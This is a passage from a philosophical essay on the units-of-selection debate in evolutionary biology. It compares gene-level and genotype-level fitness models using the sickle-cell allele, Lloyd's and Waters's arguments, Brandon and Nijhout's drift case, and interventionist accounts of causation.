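Defenders of the gene's-eye view have often cited meiotic drive as evidence for it. A driving allele can spread while harming the organisms that carry it, which is puzzling if one asks only what benefits organisms. But this use of drive fits badly with Dawkins's later claim that the genic and organismic views are two ways of seeing the same facts, because if they are, no kind of case should favour one over the other.

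In *The Units and Levels of Selection*, the philosopher Okasha resolves the difficulty by separating a process from a perspective. The process occurs when genes within a single organism differ in fitness, as they do in meiotic drive. The perspective involves tracking gene frequencies, which is possible whenever selection changes them, whether among genes, organisms or groups. Okasha reserves the name "genic selection" for the process, which he considers relatively rare. He credits this approach to Sober and Wilson, among others. In *Unto Others*, Sober and Wilson blamed much of the hostility to group selection on a "massive confusion between process and perspective" (quoted in Boucher).

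In Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's parameters, genic selection in Okasha's sense occurs when α₁ differs from β₁, or equivalently when φ₁ is not one half. In the sickle-cell case α₁ and β₁ are both 0.5, so all the selection is among children, although one can still describe it from the gene's point of view. In the example where all three genotypes have a fitness of 1, all the selection occurs within heterozygotes.

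This test compares two alleles in the same body. Sterelny, Kitcher and Waters instead compared alleles beside the same partner, which usually means comparing different bodies. An S beside an A leaves 0.5 copies, and an A beside an A leaves 0.45. Both comparisons are legitimate. The first shows whether the alleles compete within a body, and the second shows what difference it makes to have one allele instead of the other. A biologist can therefore accept that S makes a difference to survival but deny that there is genic selection in Okasha's sense.

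### Gestalt-switching

Kerr and Godfrey-Smith call their position "gestalt-switching pluralism", after drawings like the Necker cube. Other pluralists had argued that a researcher might have good reason to prefer one description in a particular case. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith add that switching between the two descriptions is useful even when thinking about a single case, because "each perspective makes some facts vivid and obscures others."

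They illustrate this with altruism. Sober and Wilson define an altruistic trait as one that lowers an individual's fitness relative to the rest of its group but raises the fitness of the group. In collective terms, this means that A's share of a mixed group's output is smaller than its share of the members, and that output rises with the number of A's. Both conditions are easy to check from φ and π, but in contextual terms the condition on group output becomes a cumbersome comparison of two sums.

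But this definition covers cases that evolve in opposite ways. One is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs Robert Axelrod used in his computer tournament. Another is a game that Kerr and Godfrey-Smith invented, in which two people ride a tandem bicycle for a $20 prize, which they share equally. Each rider can spend $1 on special shoes. The pair's chance of winning is 0% if neither rider buys them, 50% if one does, and 100% if both do. A stands for a cooperator in the first game and a rider who buys the shoes in the second.

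| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Tandem bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Total payoff with no, one or two A's | 2, 5, 6 | 0, 9, 18 |
| A's share in a mixed pair | 0 | 4/9 |
| Gain from being A if the partner is B | 0 − 1 = −1 | 4 − 0 = +4 |
| Gain from being A if the partner is A | 3 − 5 = −2 | 9 − 5 = +4 |

Both games meet Sober and Wilson's definition. But if the payoffs are fitnesses and pairs form at random, A dies out in the Prisoner's Dilemma and takes over in the bicycle game. A rider with the shoes always ends up with $1 less than a partner without them, but would end up with another $4 less by riding without the shoes. The contextual numbers show this $4 difference directly, because they make it easy to compare different types with the same partner.

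The parasite *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* is a case where both descriptions can help. Its adults live in the livers of cows and sheep, and its young pass through snails and then ants. One parasite forms a cyst in the ant's brain and dies. The ant then climbs to the tip of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it along with the remaining parasites.

In Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's simplified version, each ant swallows six parasites. If at least one is an altruist, one altruist dies in the ant's brain and the other five parasites all reach a cow or sheep. If all six are selfish, each has a 10% chance of doing so. The collective description shows that a brain worm raises its group's expected number of survivors from 0.6 to 5, and that additional altruists do not raise this number further.

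The contextual description shows when altruists can spread. A lone altruist always dies, so a few altruists scattered at random among ants would do worse than selfish parasites. Suppose instead that a snail picks up three eggs at random, each egg produces two identical parasites, and an ant swallows all six. Every altruist is now with at least one other, so its chance of survival is at least one half. Parasites in entirely selfish groups have only a 10% chance, so altruists spread when they are rare. When altruists are common, selfish parasites spread, because a selfish parasite in a group with four altruists always survives, while each member of an all-altruist group has a five-in-six chance. Both types therefore persist.

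Biologists use both kinds of description, though usually in different fields. Population geneticists normally assign fitness to genotypes, which makes their models collective, while game theorists assign payoffs to individual players, which makes their models contextual. In both fields the fitness usually belongs to an organism, which is the group in population genetics and the particle in game theory. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith suggest that researchers find it natural to assign fitness to organisms because they are organisms themselves.

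### What the translation leaves open about causes

Two sets of fitness parameters can be equivalent without showing whether the members of a group affect one another. The same is true of two descriptions of a couple's income. If one partner earns $30,000 and the other $20,000, their joint income is $50,000, of which the first earns 60%. Both descriptions are correct, and each follows from the other, but neither shows whether the couple run a shop together or have unrelated jobs in different towns.

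Kerr and Godfrey-Smith asked how models that assign fitness to groups relate to models that do not. They explicitly set aside whether group selection is a causal force, and declined to claim that either lower-level descriptions or pluralism is better in general. Their equations therefore support pluralism about models, but pluralism about causes needs a further argument.

Sober and Wilson replied that Kerr and Godfrey-Smith had misunderstood *Unto Others*. They denied claiming that statements about individuals always fail to explain the evolution of altruism or to capture its causes. They also saw no reason why someone who believes in selection at several levels could not use α and β. In their view, the individualist perspective seemed to have an advantage in some cases because Kerr and Godfrey-Smith had reserved those parameters for it.

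This objection is sound, since a defender of group selection can calculate α and β as well as π and φ. But it does little to weaken gestalt-switching, whose advocates encourage everyone to use both sets of parameters. It also implies that a biologist's choice of parameters does not commit them to a view about the level at which selection acts.

According to Boucher, Sober and Wilson accepted that Kerr and Godfrey-Smith had avoided the crudest form of the averaging fallacy. Their deeper objection was that the analysis did not make clear that the occurrence of group selection is always a question of fact. They thought biologists could choose between equivalent models by convention, but could not settle by convention whether group selection had taken place. Boucher considers this monism in disguise, because a model that left out a real process of group selection would then be missing something.

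A simple case supports Sober and Wilson's demand for a factual test. Suppose every A leaves two copies and every B leaves one, whatever group they are in. A group of five A's then has a total output, π, of 10 and a group of five B's has a π of 5, but group membership doesn't affect any individual's fitness. A biologist who took every difference in π as a sign of group selection would wrongly find it here. Translating into contextual terms reveals the error, because the fitness of an A, α, is 2 and the fitness of a B, β, is 1 in every group.

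Even if α rises with the number of A's, the A's may not be causing the rise, because they might gather near water, where every animal does well. Testing this would require changing the composition of groups while leaving their surroundings alone. The translation helps to frame the causal question, but only evidence about what happens when the composition of groups changes can answer it. Boucher's criticism does not show that the contextual model misses the answer, since that model can include the effect of A's on their companions without calling it group selection.

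### Populations without groups

John Maynard Smith, who discussed the paper in *Commentary on Kerr and Godfrey-Smith* (2002), had long objected to seeing group selection wherever neighbours affect one another. In 1976 he argued that kin selection, in which a trait spreads because it helps relatives, is not always group selection, because relatives can live near each other in a population without group boundaries.

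Godfrey-Smith (2006), in *Local Interaction, Multilevel Selection, and Evolutionary Transitions*, used the same distinction to limit the collective description. He imagined organisms on a square grid, each affecting the fitness of the four neighbors whose squares share an edge with its own. In a population of separate groups, if X affects Y and Y affects Z, then X also affects Z, because all three are in the same group. On the grid, X may affect Y and Y may affect Z even when X and Z are too far apart to affect each other, so the interactions do not divide the organisms into groups.

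If we put organisms in the same group whenever a chain of interactions connects them, the whole population is one group, with no others to compete against. If we instead treat each organism and its four neighbours as a cross-shaped group, there are as many groups as organisms, and each organism counts towards the output of five groups. For an organism on the arm of a cross, three of the four neighbours that affect its fitness are outside the group. Godfrey-Smith concedes that some formal description of this kind may be possible, but he thinks it abandons the idea of competition among higher-level units.

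The contextual description needs only a small change to fit the grid. It uses the number of A's among an organism's four neighbours instead of the number in a group. Altruism can still evolve if altruists tend to live beside other altruists, so that they receive more of the benefits. Several writers, including Sober and Wilson, had described such cases in terms of selection within and between groups. Godfrey-Smith answered that altruism depends on altruists having altruistic neighbours more often than others do, which does not require groups.

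He allowed that some overlap between groups is acceptable if their boundaries are reasonably clear. Pairs of alleles meet his condition exactly, because the two alleles at a locus in a body are partners only to each other. Both descriptions therefore apply to sickle-cell anaemia, but on the grid only the contextual description fits without contrived groups.

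## Whether gene-level models lose information or predict wrongly

Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's equations convert either description of the sickle-cell case into the other, but to use them, a biologist must first find out how children with each pair of alleles fare. In 2005 Lloyd argued that biologists learn this by studying organisms and groups, and that gene-level models use the results. A year later Brandon and the biologist Frederik Nijhout argued that gene-level models also make false predictions. Neither objection relies on a theory of causation, so rejecting the uniform-effect requirement does not answer them.

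### Replicators and interactors

Lloyd's argument starts from a distinction that the philosopher David Hull drew in 1980 to improve on Dawkins's division between replicators and vehicles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, Hull thought Dawkins's "replicator" covered two roles, and he introduced the word "interactor" for one of them. A replicator passes on its structure by being copied. An interactor interacts with its environment as a unit, and its traits affect how many copies its replicators leave. When a swift deer outruns a bear, the deer is the interactor and the genes that make it swift are replicators.

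"Interactor" also covers cases that "vehicle" does not. Lloyd explains that Dawkins used "vehicle" to mean something that genes build, usually a body. In meiotic drive, a gene competes directly with its partner allele, so it is an interactor as well as a replicator. Interactors can exist at any level from the gene to the group, and one process can involve interactors at several levels.

The distinction removes some apparent disagreements. When Dawkins denied that groups are units of selection, he meant that they are not replicators, while his opponents meant that groups can be interactors, and both may be right. Lloyd also treats what benefits from selection in the long run as a separate question. Williams's point about permanence belongs to that question, because in sexual species only alleles last long enough to benefit. In 1992 Williams wrote that selection always acts on interactors,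 at levels from molecules to ecosystems, although he still preferred to call replicators the units of selection.

Sterelny, Kitcher and Waters went further than Dawkins by claiming that a gene can be the interactor in any selection process if everything around it counts as its environment.

### The argument from dependence

To sort copies of S by partner, a biologist must know that the partner matters and by how much. An S beside an A gets a fitness of 1 and an S beside another S gets 0.2, which are the fitnesses of AS and SS children. Lloyd objects that Sterelny and Kitcher can get these figures only from the genotypes, and that they have no rule of their own for deciding when to divide an allele's environment. A biologist could also sort copies of S by their bearers' birth month, and could not tell from the gene-level model that this would be pointless. Lloyd concludes that their model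 is the genotype model with some parts renamed.

Lloyd's other main example is the mouse t-allele. Waters had shown how to build a gene-level model of it by sorting copies according to the allele they are paired with, the sex of the body they are in, and the make-up of the local breeding group. Lloyd asks how Waters knew to include the breeding group, which Lewontin and Dunn had introduced to explain why t was so rare in wild mice.

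Waters suggested that gene-level theorists could find the relevant environments with Lloyd's statistical criterion for finding interactors. Sterelny and Kitcher suggested adapting Brandon's screening-off test. Lloyd complains that they dismissed the search for the real unit of selection as muddled, then used its methods without defending them.

In *Pluralism without Genic Causes?*, Lloyd, Dunn and colleagues (2005) supported this charge with history. The researchers who worked out the genetics of sickle-cell anaemia in 1923 and 1947 used a diploid model, which describes people by their pairs of alleles. Lewontin and Dunn combined models of sperm, genotypes and breeding groups. Philosophers who already knew the answers produced the gene-level versions of both cases decades later.

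The sickle-cell history is weaker evidence than it looks. The works of 1923 and 1947 were about how the condition is inherited and how doctors can detect carriers. The main evidence about malaria came from Anthony Allison in 1954. He too compared children with the sickle-cell trait to children without it, but he could hardly have done otherwise, because children, not genes, catch malaria and give blood samples. How researchers collect data does not determine how they must describe the process that produced it.

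A more serious complaint concerns research methods. Williams advised biologists not to look for higher-level selection unless a gene-level account had failed, and many of them treated this advice as a law. People who believed in selection at several levels developed the methods for detecting it in flour beetles, social insects, hens and other animals. Lloyd and colleagues argue that gene-level theorists have never discovered a higher-level cause that these researchers had missed.

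In a reply quoted by Lloyd and colleagues, Waters wrote of the genotype model, "It is not as if the diploid model owns the information above the alleles." If the partner's effect on S is a fact about the allele's environment, then whoever discovered it, a gene-level theorist may use it.

The genotype model also depends on facts from outside it. To predict the next generation's genotypes from those of the adults, it needs a rule for how often an AS parent passes on each allele, which is a fact about eggs and sperm. Lloyd accepts this and credits Lewontin with the point that models confined to genotypes are faulty for the same reason as models confined to alleles. The 2005 reply describes the two kinds of model as "derivative from one another". But if each kind depends on the other, that dependence is not a reason to prefer either.

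According to Lloyd and colleagues, Waters also retracted claims in his 1990 paper with Kitcher and Sterelny that had seemed to favour the genic view. He conceded that practical considerations favour multilevel models where those models are adequate. He now described the sickle-cell models as dividing up the same causes in different ways, which he called "parsing".

Lloyd and colleagues think that parsing leaves too little of the original position. The gene-level and genotype models would be real alternatives, they say, only if they contained different causes. If the causes are the same, a biologist is only choosing where to draw the line between the selected thing and its surroundings. They object that no independent gene-level causal model exists, but they deny being monists who think that only the genotype model is true.

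Pluralism about the sickle-cell case requires two correct causal descriptions of one process. These may share every fact they contain, so pluralism can hold even if the gene-level model is not independent. A model derived from another can be just as accurate as the original, but someone who only derives models this way will not discover anything new about the process. Lloyd's argument is therefore a good one against treating the gene's view as a sufficient guide to research, but a much weaker one against the truth of gene-level descriptions.

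### How many variables a gene-level model needs

A separate question is which quantities a model must track to predict their future values. In *The Dimensions of Selection*, Godfrey-Smith and Lewontin (1993) examined how this mathematical question bears on the causal question about units of selection. They used state spaces, which are sets of quantities that describe a population at a given time, such as its allele frequencies or genotype frequencies.

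According to Lloyd, they proved that one can write ordinary models of selection in terms of either alleles or genotypes, but the allele version turned out to have a genotype fitness in the middle of it. The sickle-cell case shows what this means. If q is the frequency of S and p that of A, the frequency of S a generation later is

q′ = q(p × 1 + q × 0.2) / (0.9p² + 2pq + 0.2q²).

The allele frequency is the only quantity that changes here, since p is 1 − q. But the fixed numbers, 0.9, 1 and 0.2, are the fitnesses of the three genotypes rather than of the alleles. In 2008 Lloyd and colleagues introduced the term "parametric sufficiency" for having the right fixed numbers, as distinct from dynamical sufficiency, which is having the right changing ones. Under random mating, the allele frequency is dynamically sufficient for sickle-cell anaemia, but one fixed fitness per allele is not parametrically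 sufficient.

In other situations, even the allele frequency is not enough to track how a population changes. If plants fertilise themselves and there is no selection, each generation has half as many heterozygotes as the last. A population that starts with 25% AA, 50% Aa and 25% aa will have 37.5%, 25% and 37.5% after one generation, and 43.75%, 12.5% and 43.75% after two. The frequency of A stays at 50% throughout.

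Lloyd and colleagues argue against claims of equivalence using a case with selection, drawn from 1978 work by Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman. In the 1978 model, parents with a certain allele, A, help their young but have lower fitness themselves. Suppose that only AA mothers help, that their help adds 0.4 to the fitness of each offspring, and that being AA subtracts 0.1 from an individual's own fitness. Consider two populations in which A has a frequency of 50% and mating is random. In the first, a quarter of the mothers are AA and half are Aa. In the second, half are AA and none are Aa. Both populations produce the same mixture of newborn genotypes, but twice as many newborns in the second have a helpful mother. A rises to 51.2% in the first population and 53.2% in the second. Someone who knew only the allele frequency could not predict which increase would occur.

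Allele frequencies leave out even more when loci interact. For ten loci with two alleles each, ten allele frequencies are enough only if alleles at different loci combine independently. Selection on combinations, as in Lewontin's grasshoppers, generally destroys that independence. A modeller may then have to track 1,023 frequencies, because there are 1,024 possible kinds of egg or sperm and the last frequency follows from the others.

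Lloyd reports that Lewontin, in their correspondence, concluded from such cases that anyone who averages an allele's fitness over its partners must know how often it has each partner. Under random mating, one can calculate these proportions from allele frequencies, but one has to look at genotypes to confirm that mating is random. The only alternative, he argued, is to measure each allele's fitness again in every generation, which would produce a new model each time, unconnected to the last, and no predictions.

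Lewontin's conclusion holds for models that contain only allele frequencies and averaged gene fitnesses. A gene-level model can also include the number of S copies paired with another S and the number paired with an A. It then has as many variables as the genotype model and makes the same predictions. Lloyd would call this a genotype model under another name, and for purposes of calculation she is right.

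However, the number of variables needed for prediction does not show what selection acts on. Predicting later generations of the self-fertilising plants requires genotype frequencies even though no selection occurs, so needing them does not imply that selection acts on genotypes. If all homozygotes die and mating is random, one allele frequency is enough to predict every later generation, even though survival depends entirely on the genotype.

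Having few variables can also mislead. The biologists Lee Dugatkin and Hudson Kern Reeve claimed in 1994 that gene, individual, kin and group selection must be fundamentally the same, because a single condition covers them all. The condition is that an allele's frequency across all groups is higher after selection than before. Lloyd and colleagues point out that this hides the causes of the change. The condition is true whenever selection has made an allele more common, so it can't be used to tell how that happened.

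Genotypes are not a complete description either. A genotype that breeds early gains in a growing population and loses in a shrinking one. Suppose early breeders have two young after a year and then die, while late breeders have three after two years. If all the young survive, an early breeder has four descendants after two years and a late breeder has three. If the breeding schedules stay the same but only 30% of the young survive, an early breeder averages 0.36 descendants and a late breeder 0.9. Lloyd and colleagues conclude that the fixed genotype fitnesses in textbooks are at best approximations. This also weakens Sober and Lewontin's contrast between steady genotype fitnesses and shifting gene fitnesses.

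### Drift near an equilibrium

Both sides had agreed that averaged gene fitnesses, recalculated in each generation, give the right allele frequencies when mating is random, until Brandon and Nijhout denied it in *The Empirical Nonequivalence of Genic and Genotypic Models of Selection* (2006, reprinted in 2017). They thought the debate had dragged on because critics of genic selection relied on disputed views about explanation and causation, and that showing that gene-level models make a false prediction would settle it without philosophical argument.

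Brandon and Nijhout's main case is heterozygote superiority, where the heterozygote has a fitness of 1 and each homozygote has a fitness of 0.5. Selection brings both alleles to a frequency of 50% and keeps them there. At that point the averaged gene fitnesses are equal, so the gene-level model shows no selection, while the genotype model shows it at full strength. In an infinitely large population, both models predict that the frequencies will stay at 50%. In a finite one, drift will move them away from 50%, and Brandon and Nijhout argue that only the genotype model then predicts that selection will bring them back.

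They needed a way to compare the strength of selection with that of drift, and adapted one from a 1979 textbook by the biologist Joan Roughgarden. It uses the product 4Ns, where N is the effective size of the population. If 4Ns is 10 or more, selection dominates. If it is 0.1 or less, drift dominates, and in between neither does. For the gene-level model they replaced s with s*, the proportional difference between the averaged fitnesses of the two alleles:

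s* = s(2p − 1) / (1 + ps − s),

where p is the frequency of A. At p = 0.5 this is zero, so 4Ns* is zero too, and they concluded that a genic selectionist must expect drift to dominate the passage to the next generation.

In *Is there an Empirical Disagreement between Genic and Genotypic Selection Models?* (2011), Weinberger replied that Brandon and Nijhout had changed the unit of measurement without converting the thresholds. Suppose Sara counts as "much faster" than Mike if she runs at least 1 km an hour faster. Someone who switches to miles must lower the threshold to 0.62. If they leave it at 1, the two definitions will sometimes give different answers about whether Sara is much faster, but the speeds in either unit will still predict the same winner and the same margin.

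The same conversion works for s*. In a population of 100, selection dominates by the genotype standard if s is at least 0.025. Substituting 0.025 into the formula for s* gives the matching threshold at each frequency. For p above one half, this threshold is (2p − 1)/(0.4N + p − 1).

| Frequency of A | s* | 4Ns* | Label with unconverted thresholds | Converted threshold for s* | Label after conversion |
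|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | Drift dominates | 0 | None |
| 0.51 | 0.013 | 5.3 | Neither dominates | 0.0005 | Selection dominates |
| 0.60 | 0.125 | 50 | Selection dominates | 0.005 | Selection dominates |

The genotype model has 4Ns = 200 and the label "selection dominates" in every row. After conversion, the gene-level model gives the same label except at exactly 50%. s* is zero there however strong selection is, so the model gives no label. Weinberger counts this as a gap in the model's information, not as a false prediction. He adds that the labels have no predictive content. The chance that a population strays from equilibrium depends on N and s, not on whether the result is called "drift" or "selection".

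### Frozen and recomputed fitnesses

In the sickle-cell case, the gene-level model predicts wrongly if the modeller keeps using the same averaged fitnesses after allele frequencies change. At equilibrium S has a frequency of 0.111, and both averaged gene fitnesses are 0.911. Suppose that chance (a small group founding a new village, for example) reduces S to 0.05. If the modeller keeps using 0.911 for both alleles, the model predicts that S will stay at 0.05 apart from further drift. If the modeller recomputes the averages, they are 0.905 for A and 0.96 for S. S then rises to about 0.053 in one generation, 0.078 in ten and 0.096 in twenty, on its way back to 0.111.

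If the fitnesses are held fixed at 0.905 and 0.96, the model predicts that S will eventually replace A entirely, which is clearly false for a malarial region. Fixing them at other values is no better. But Brandon and Nijhout's own formula for s* contains p, so s* must be recomputed whenever the frequency changes. A ball at the bottom of a bowl and a ball on a table both rest on level spots. Someone who measures the slope only at those spots cannot tell which ball will roll back after a push, but someone who measures it all over both surfaces can.

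Brandon and Nijhout anticipated the objection that the conflict comes only from comparing s with s*. They answered that the models still differ because only the genotype model represents selection as actively maintaining the equilibrium. Weinberger replies that they never derive a conflicting prediction from this difference. The values of s* on either side of 50% already imply that the frequency will return to 50%, and "maintaining" predicts nothing more. Those values do not show *why* the frequency returns, but that is the old objection about explanation, which Brandon and Nijhout had hoped not to rely on.

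Both sides in this exchange take a gene-level model to be one that makes its predictions with s*. Waters meant a model that gives an allele a separate fitness for each partner it can be paired with. In such a model, selection among alleles continues at equilibrium, so the claim in *The Empirical Nonequivalence of Genic and Genotypic Models of Selection* that selection disappears there is false of it. Brandon and Nijhout did not regard such models as rivals to the genotype model, because the partner-by-partner fitnesses include the genotype fitnesses. Their objection to pluralists therefore depends on Lloyd's and is only as strong as hers.

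### What recomputed averages still leave out

Very different biological causes can produce the same complete list of averaged gene fitnesses, with one pair for every possible frequency. Weinberger cites work by Naoyuki Takahata and Masatoshi Nei on immune-system genes, in which the same gene fitnesses could come from heterozygote superiority or from genotype fitnesses that themselves vary with frequency. In a hypothetical pair of populations, heterozygotes might always be the fittest in one, as in Brandon and Nijhout's case, while rare genotypes have an advantage in the other, perhaps because parasites adapt to common ones.

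| | AA | Aa | aa | Averaged fitness of A | Averaged fitness of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heterozygotes fittest, A at 50% | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Rare genotypes fittest, A at 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Heterozygotes fittest, A at 80% | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Rare genotypes fittest, A at 80% | 0.54 | 0.84 | 1.14 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

With suitable genotype fitnesses, the two populations' averages also agree at every other frequency. Yet when the frequency is 50%, half of all homozygotes in one population die because of their genotype, while in the other population, genotype makes no difference to survival. Sober and Lewontin are therefore right that the averages lose information, even when a modeller recomputes them every generation.

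The lost information can matter for prediction in a small population. Suppose A is at 50% in both populations and chance leaves only 100 of the surviving adults to breed. Where heterozygotes are fittest, two thirds of the survivors are heterozygotes, which carry one copy of each allele, so the frequency of A among the breeders has a standard deviation of about 2.9 percentage points. Where rare genotypes are fittest, only half of the survivors are heterozygotes, and the standard deviation is about 3.5 points. In the extreme case where all homozygotes die, every breeder carries one A and one a, so the frequency is exactly 50% however few breed. Brandon and Nijhout excluded that case because, on Brandon's view, drift is impossible in it.

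This is the closest case to the false prediction they were looking for. A modeller who knew only that both alleles have an average fitness of 0.75, and who assumed that gene copies survive independently, would expect 3.5 points of scatter in both populations and be wrong about one of them. The error would come from assuming independence, because the averages alone do not imply either figure. A model with context-specific fitnesses gives the right figure for each population if it also includes the fact that the two alleles in a body live or die together.

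## Testing causal claims by intervention

A model that gives each allele a separate fitness for each allele it can be paired with makes the same predictions as a genotype model, so observing gene frequencies cannot show which model describes the causes of selection. Experiments seem more promising, because an experimenter can change one thing and see what else changes. The philosopher James Woodward based a theory of causation on this idea in *Making Things Happen* (2003), and Waters used it in 2005 to defend pluralism about the sickle-cell case.

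### Woodward's account and the marble toy

On Woodward's account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y or the probability of Y. An intervention is a change to X that affects Y, if at all, only through X. It doesn't have to be a change that anyone can make. People can't move the moon, but the moon still causes tides, because moving it would change them.

In Sober's toy, all the small marbles are green, so colour perfectly predicts which marbles will fall through the holes. But painting a green marble red doesn't change where it ends up, while grinding down a large red marble lets it fall through. Size is therefore a cause of a marble's position, while colour is only correlated with it.

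The words "only through X" rule out swapping a small green marble for a large red one as an intervention on colour. The red marble would stay at the top, but the swap also changes the size.

The S allele passes Woodward's test. Changing one A to an S in a newly conceived AA child, with everything else held fixed, would raise the child's expected fitness where malaria is common. The same change would lower the expected fitness of an AS child, but S still counts as a cause because Woodward, unlike Sober, does not require a cause to work in the same direction in every context.

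The genotype also passes the test in the same experiment. Changing one A to an S in an AA child changes the child's genotype to AS, so the experiment gives no reason to attribute the result to the allele rather than the genotype, or vice versa.

### Circumference and diameter

Waters thought this was true of the whole dispute. In *Why Genic and Multilevel Selection Theories Are Here to Stay*, he used Woodward's theory to analyse Sober's distinction between "selection of" and "selection for". He concluded that the distinction separates true causes from "pseudocauses", such as the colour of the marbles, but cannot separate genes from genotypes, whose fitnesses he compared to the diameter and circumference of a circle.

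A marble's circumference is always about 3.14 times its diameter, so any intervention that changes one, such as grinding the marble down, also changes the other. No experiment could therefore show that the holes select for a small diameter and not for a small circumference, and it is pointless to ask which of them really causes the marble to fall. The same question about size and colour has an answer because paint changes a marble's colour without changing its size.

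The comparison fits context-specific gene fitnesses well. With normal inheritance, if a new strain of malaria causes AS children to leave 10% fewer offspring, S alleles paired with A also leave 10% fewer copies.

Meiotic drive weakens this link, because a change in how often AS parents pass on S would alter the success of S when paired with A without changing how many offspring those parents have. But Kerr and Godfrey-Smith showed with their translation equations that the genotype's total output and the alleles' shares of it together still correspond exactly to the success of the two alleles.

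Like the argument about partners, this one is no help to a genic monist, since it gives neither fitness priority over the other.

### Averaged fitnesses under the same test

The sickle-cell figures suggest that the comparison with circles fails for averaged gene fitnesses, a conclusion that goes beyond Waters's argument. A marble's circumference never changes unless its diameter does, but the averaged fitness of S falls from 0.96 to 0.911 as S spreads from 5% to 11.1%, even though the genotype fitnesses stay the same.

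Conversely, the fitnesses of the genotypes can change while the averaged fitness of S stays the same. Suppose that S is at 5%, a better treatment for anaemia raises the fitness of SS from 0.2 to 0.39, and a new strain of malaria lowers that of AS from 1 to 0.99. The averaged fitness of S is then 0.05 × 0.39 + 0.95 × 0.99, which is still 0.96.

This does not establish that averaged fitness is a pseudocause, like colour. To test whether it is a cause, we need to change the averaged fitness of S without affecting the later frequency of S in any other way. Bringing more carriers of S into the region would fail this requirement, because it would lower the averaged fitness of S but also directly raise the later frequency of S, much as swapping marbles changes size along with colour.

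Treating SS children is a cleaner intervention. If S has a frequency of 5% and treatment raises the fitness of SS from 0.2 to 0.6, the averaged fitness of S rises from 0.96 to 0.98 and that of A stays at 0.905. Averaged fitness does make a difference in this case, since S is at 5.39% a generation later instead of 5.29%.

The averaged fitness of S can be raised in more than one way, which complicates the test. Raising the fitness of AS from 1 to about 1.021 would also bring the averaged fitness of S to 0.98, while increasing that of A only slightly.

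| | Averaged fitness of S now | S after one generation | S at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.96 | 5.29% | 11.1% |
| SS children fare better | 0.98 | 5.39% | 20.0% |
| AS children fare better | 0.98 | 5.39% | 12.8% |

The two ways of raising the averaged fitness of S to 0.98 thus have nearly the same effect on the next generation but different effects in the long run. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines described the same difficulty in 2004 using total cholesterol, which is the sum of a harmful kind and one they took to be protective. Raising a patient's total has no definite effect on the risk of heart disease unless the kind to be raised is specified.

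Sober and Lewontin's charge therefore has some force against averaged gene fitnesses, even on a theory of causation that does not require causes to have uniform effects. An averaged gene fitness is a cause of the next generation's frequencies, but an ambiguous cause of anything later. The charge does not apply to context-specific gene fitnesses, because an intervention on one specifies which children it affects.

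### Changing one parameter at a time

Two sets of parameters that yield the same predictions may still respond differently to the same physical change. Woodward holds that a good causal model represents distinct mechanisms separately, so that changing one need not disturb the others. In *Gestalt-Switching and the Evolutionary Transitions* (2013), Godfrey-Smith and Kerr proposed a "near-variant test" for judging which of two descriptions that make the same predictions is causally better. A near variant is a system that differs only slightly from the one under study. These ideas suggest preferring the parameters that a physical change alters one at a time.

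In the sickle-cell case, one can describe an AS parent's contribution by the number of copies of A and of S it leaves (α₁ and β₁), or by the total number of copies (π₁) and A's share of them (φ₁). Three imaginary changes affect these numbers differently.

| | α₁ | β₁ | π₁ | φ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fewer heterozygotes survive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
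| A gains and S is unaffected | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.545 |
| A gains at the expense of S | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |

If malaria kills more AS children, only π₁ changes in the collective description, while both numbers change in the contextual one. Meiotic drive changes only φ₁, because sperm from the same male compete for the same eggs, so one allele gains only what the other loses.

A change that helps A without affecting S is easier to imagine in a wind-pollinated plant. Suppose an experimenter treats heterozygous plants so that more of their A-carrying pollen survives the journey to other plants. In a large population, the extra grains compete mostly with pollen from other plants, so the treated plants' S-carrying pollen does about as well as before. Only α₁ changes in the contextual description, but both numbers change in the collective description.

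It is less clear whether these differences give a factual reason for preferring one description or only a practical one. A shower may have separate taps for hot and cold water, or a mixer with one control for the total flow and another for the temperature. Both can deliver water at the same flow and temperature. With separate taps, a person can change the flow of hot water alone, but changing the temperature without changing the total flow takes two adjustments. With a mixer, a person can change the temperature alone, but changing only the flow of hot water takes two adjustments. Which quantities can be adjusted separately is a fact about the plumbing, and anyone who repairs showers needs to know it. But even with separate taps, the water has a real temperature and will scald if it is too hot.

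Similarly, malaria kills whole children, along with both of their alleles. This is a factual reason to prefer the genotype model as a description of how malaria works, but it does not make the contextual description false. Malaria does reduce the number of copies that S leaves beside A, and that reduction slows the spread of S.

Which description is preferable also depends on the change being explained. The same plants could suffer a disease that kills heterozygotes and then receive the treatment that helps only A-carrying pollen. The collective parameters would suit the disease, while the contextual parameters would suit the treatment. So the test can show which description better matches a particular mechanism, but it may not identify one that is best for everything that happens to a population.

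Godfrey-Smith and Kerr's paper also described five stages by which new kinds of individuals, such as multicellular organisms, might evolve. In *A coarse-graining account of individuality* (2023), the philosopher Pierrick Bourrat reads that account as a modelling exercise without any claim about what really exists. But someone who takes this view of the models can still accept that there are facts about what a disease or treatment would change.

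### Causal graphs and the proper level

In *The Relation between Kin and Multilevel Selection* (2016), Okasha applied causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects, to a related dispute. Kin selection models usually assign the effects of a social trait to individuals and their relatives, while multilevel models divide them between groups and their members. Okasha argued that the two kinds of model can give the same change in gene frequency even when one represents its causes better. A causal graph of the system can show when only one of them is apt.

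Suppose that two monkeys remove parasites from each other's fur. Each monkey's grooming affects its partner's health. We can add up the health of the pair, but the sum is not a further cause, since changing it requires changing the health of one monkey or the other. In the tandem bicycle race, by contrast, the riders' shoes affect whether the pair wins, and winning determines how much money each rider receives. If someone fixed the race so that the pair always won, the shoes would make no difference to the prize. The pair's success is therefore a causal step between the riders' choices and their payoffs, so a description in terms of pairs is apt.

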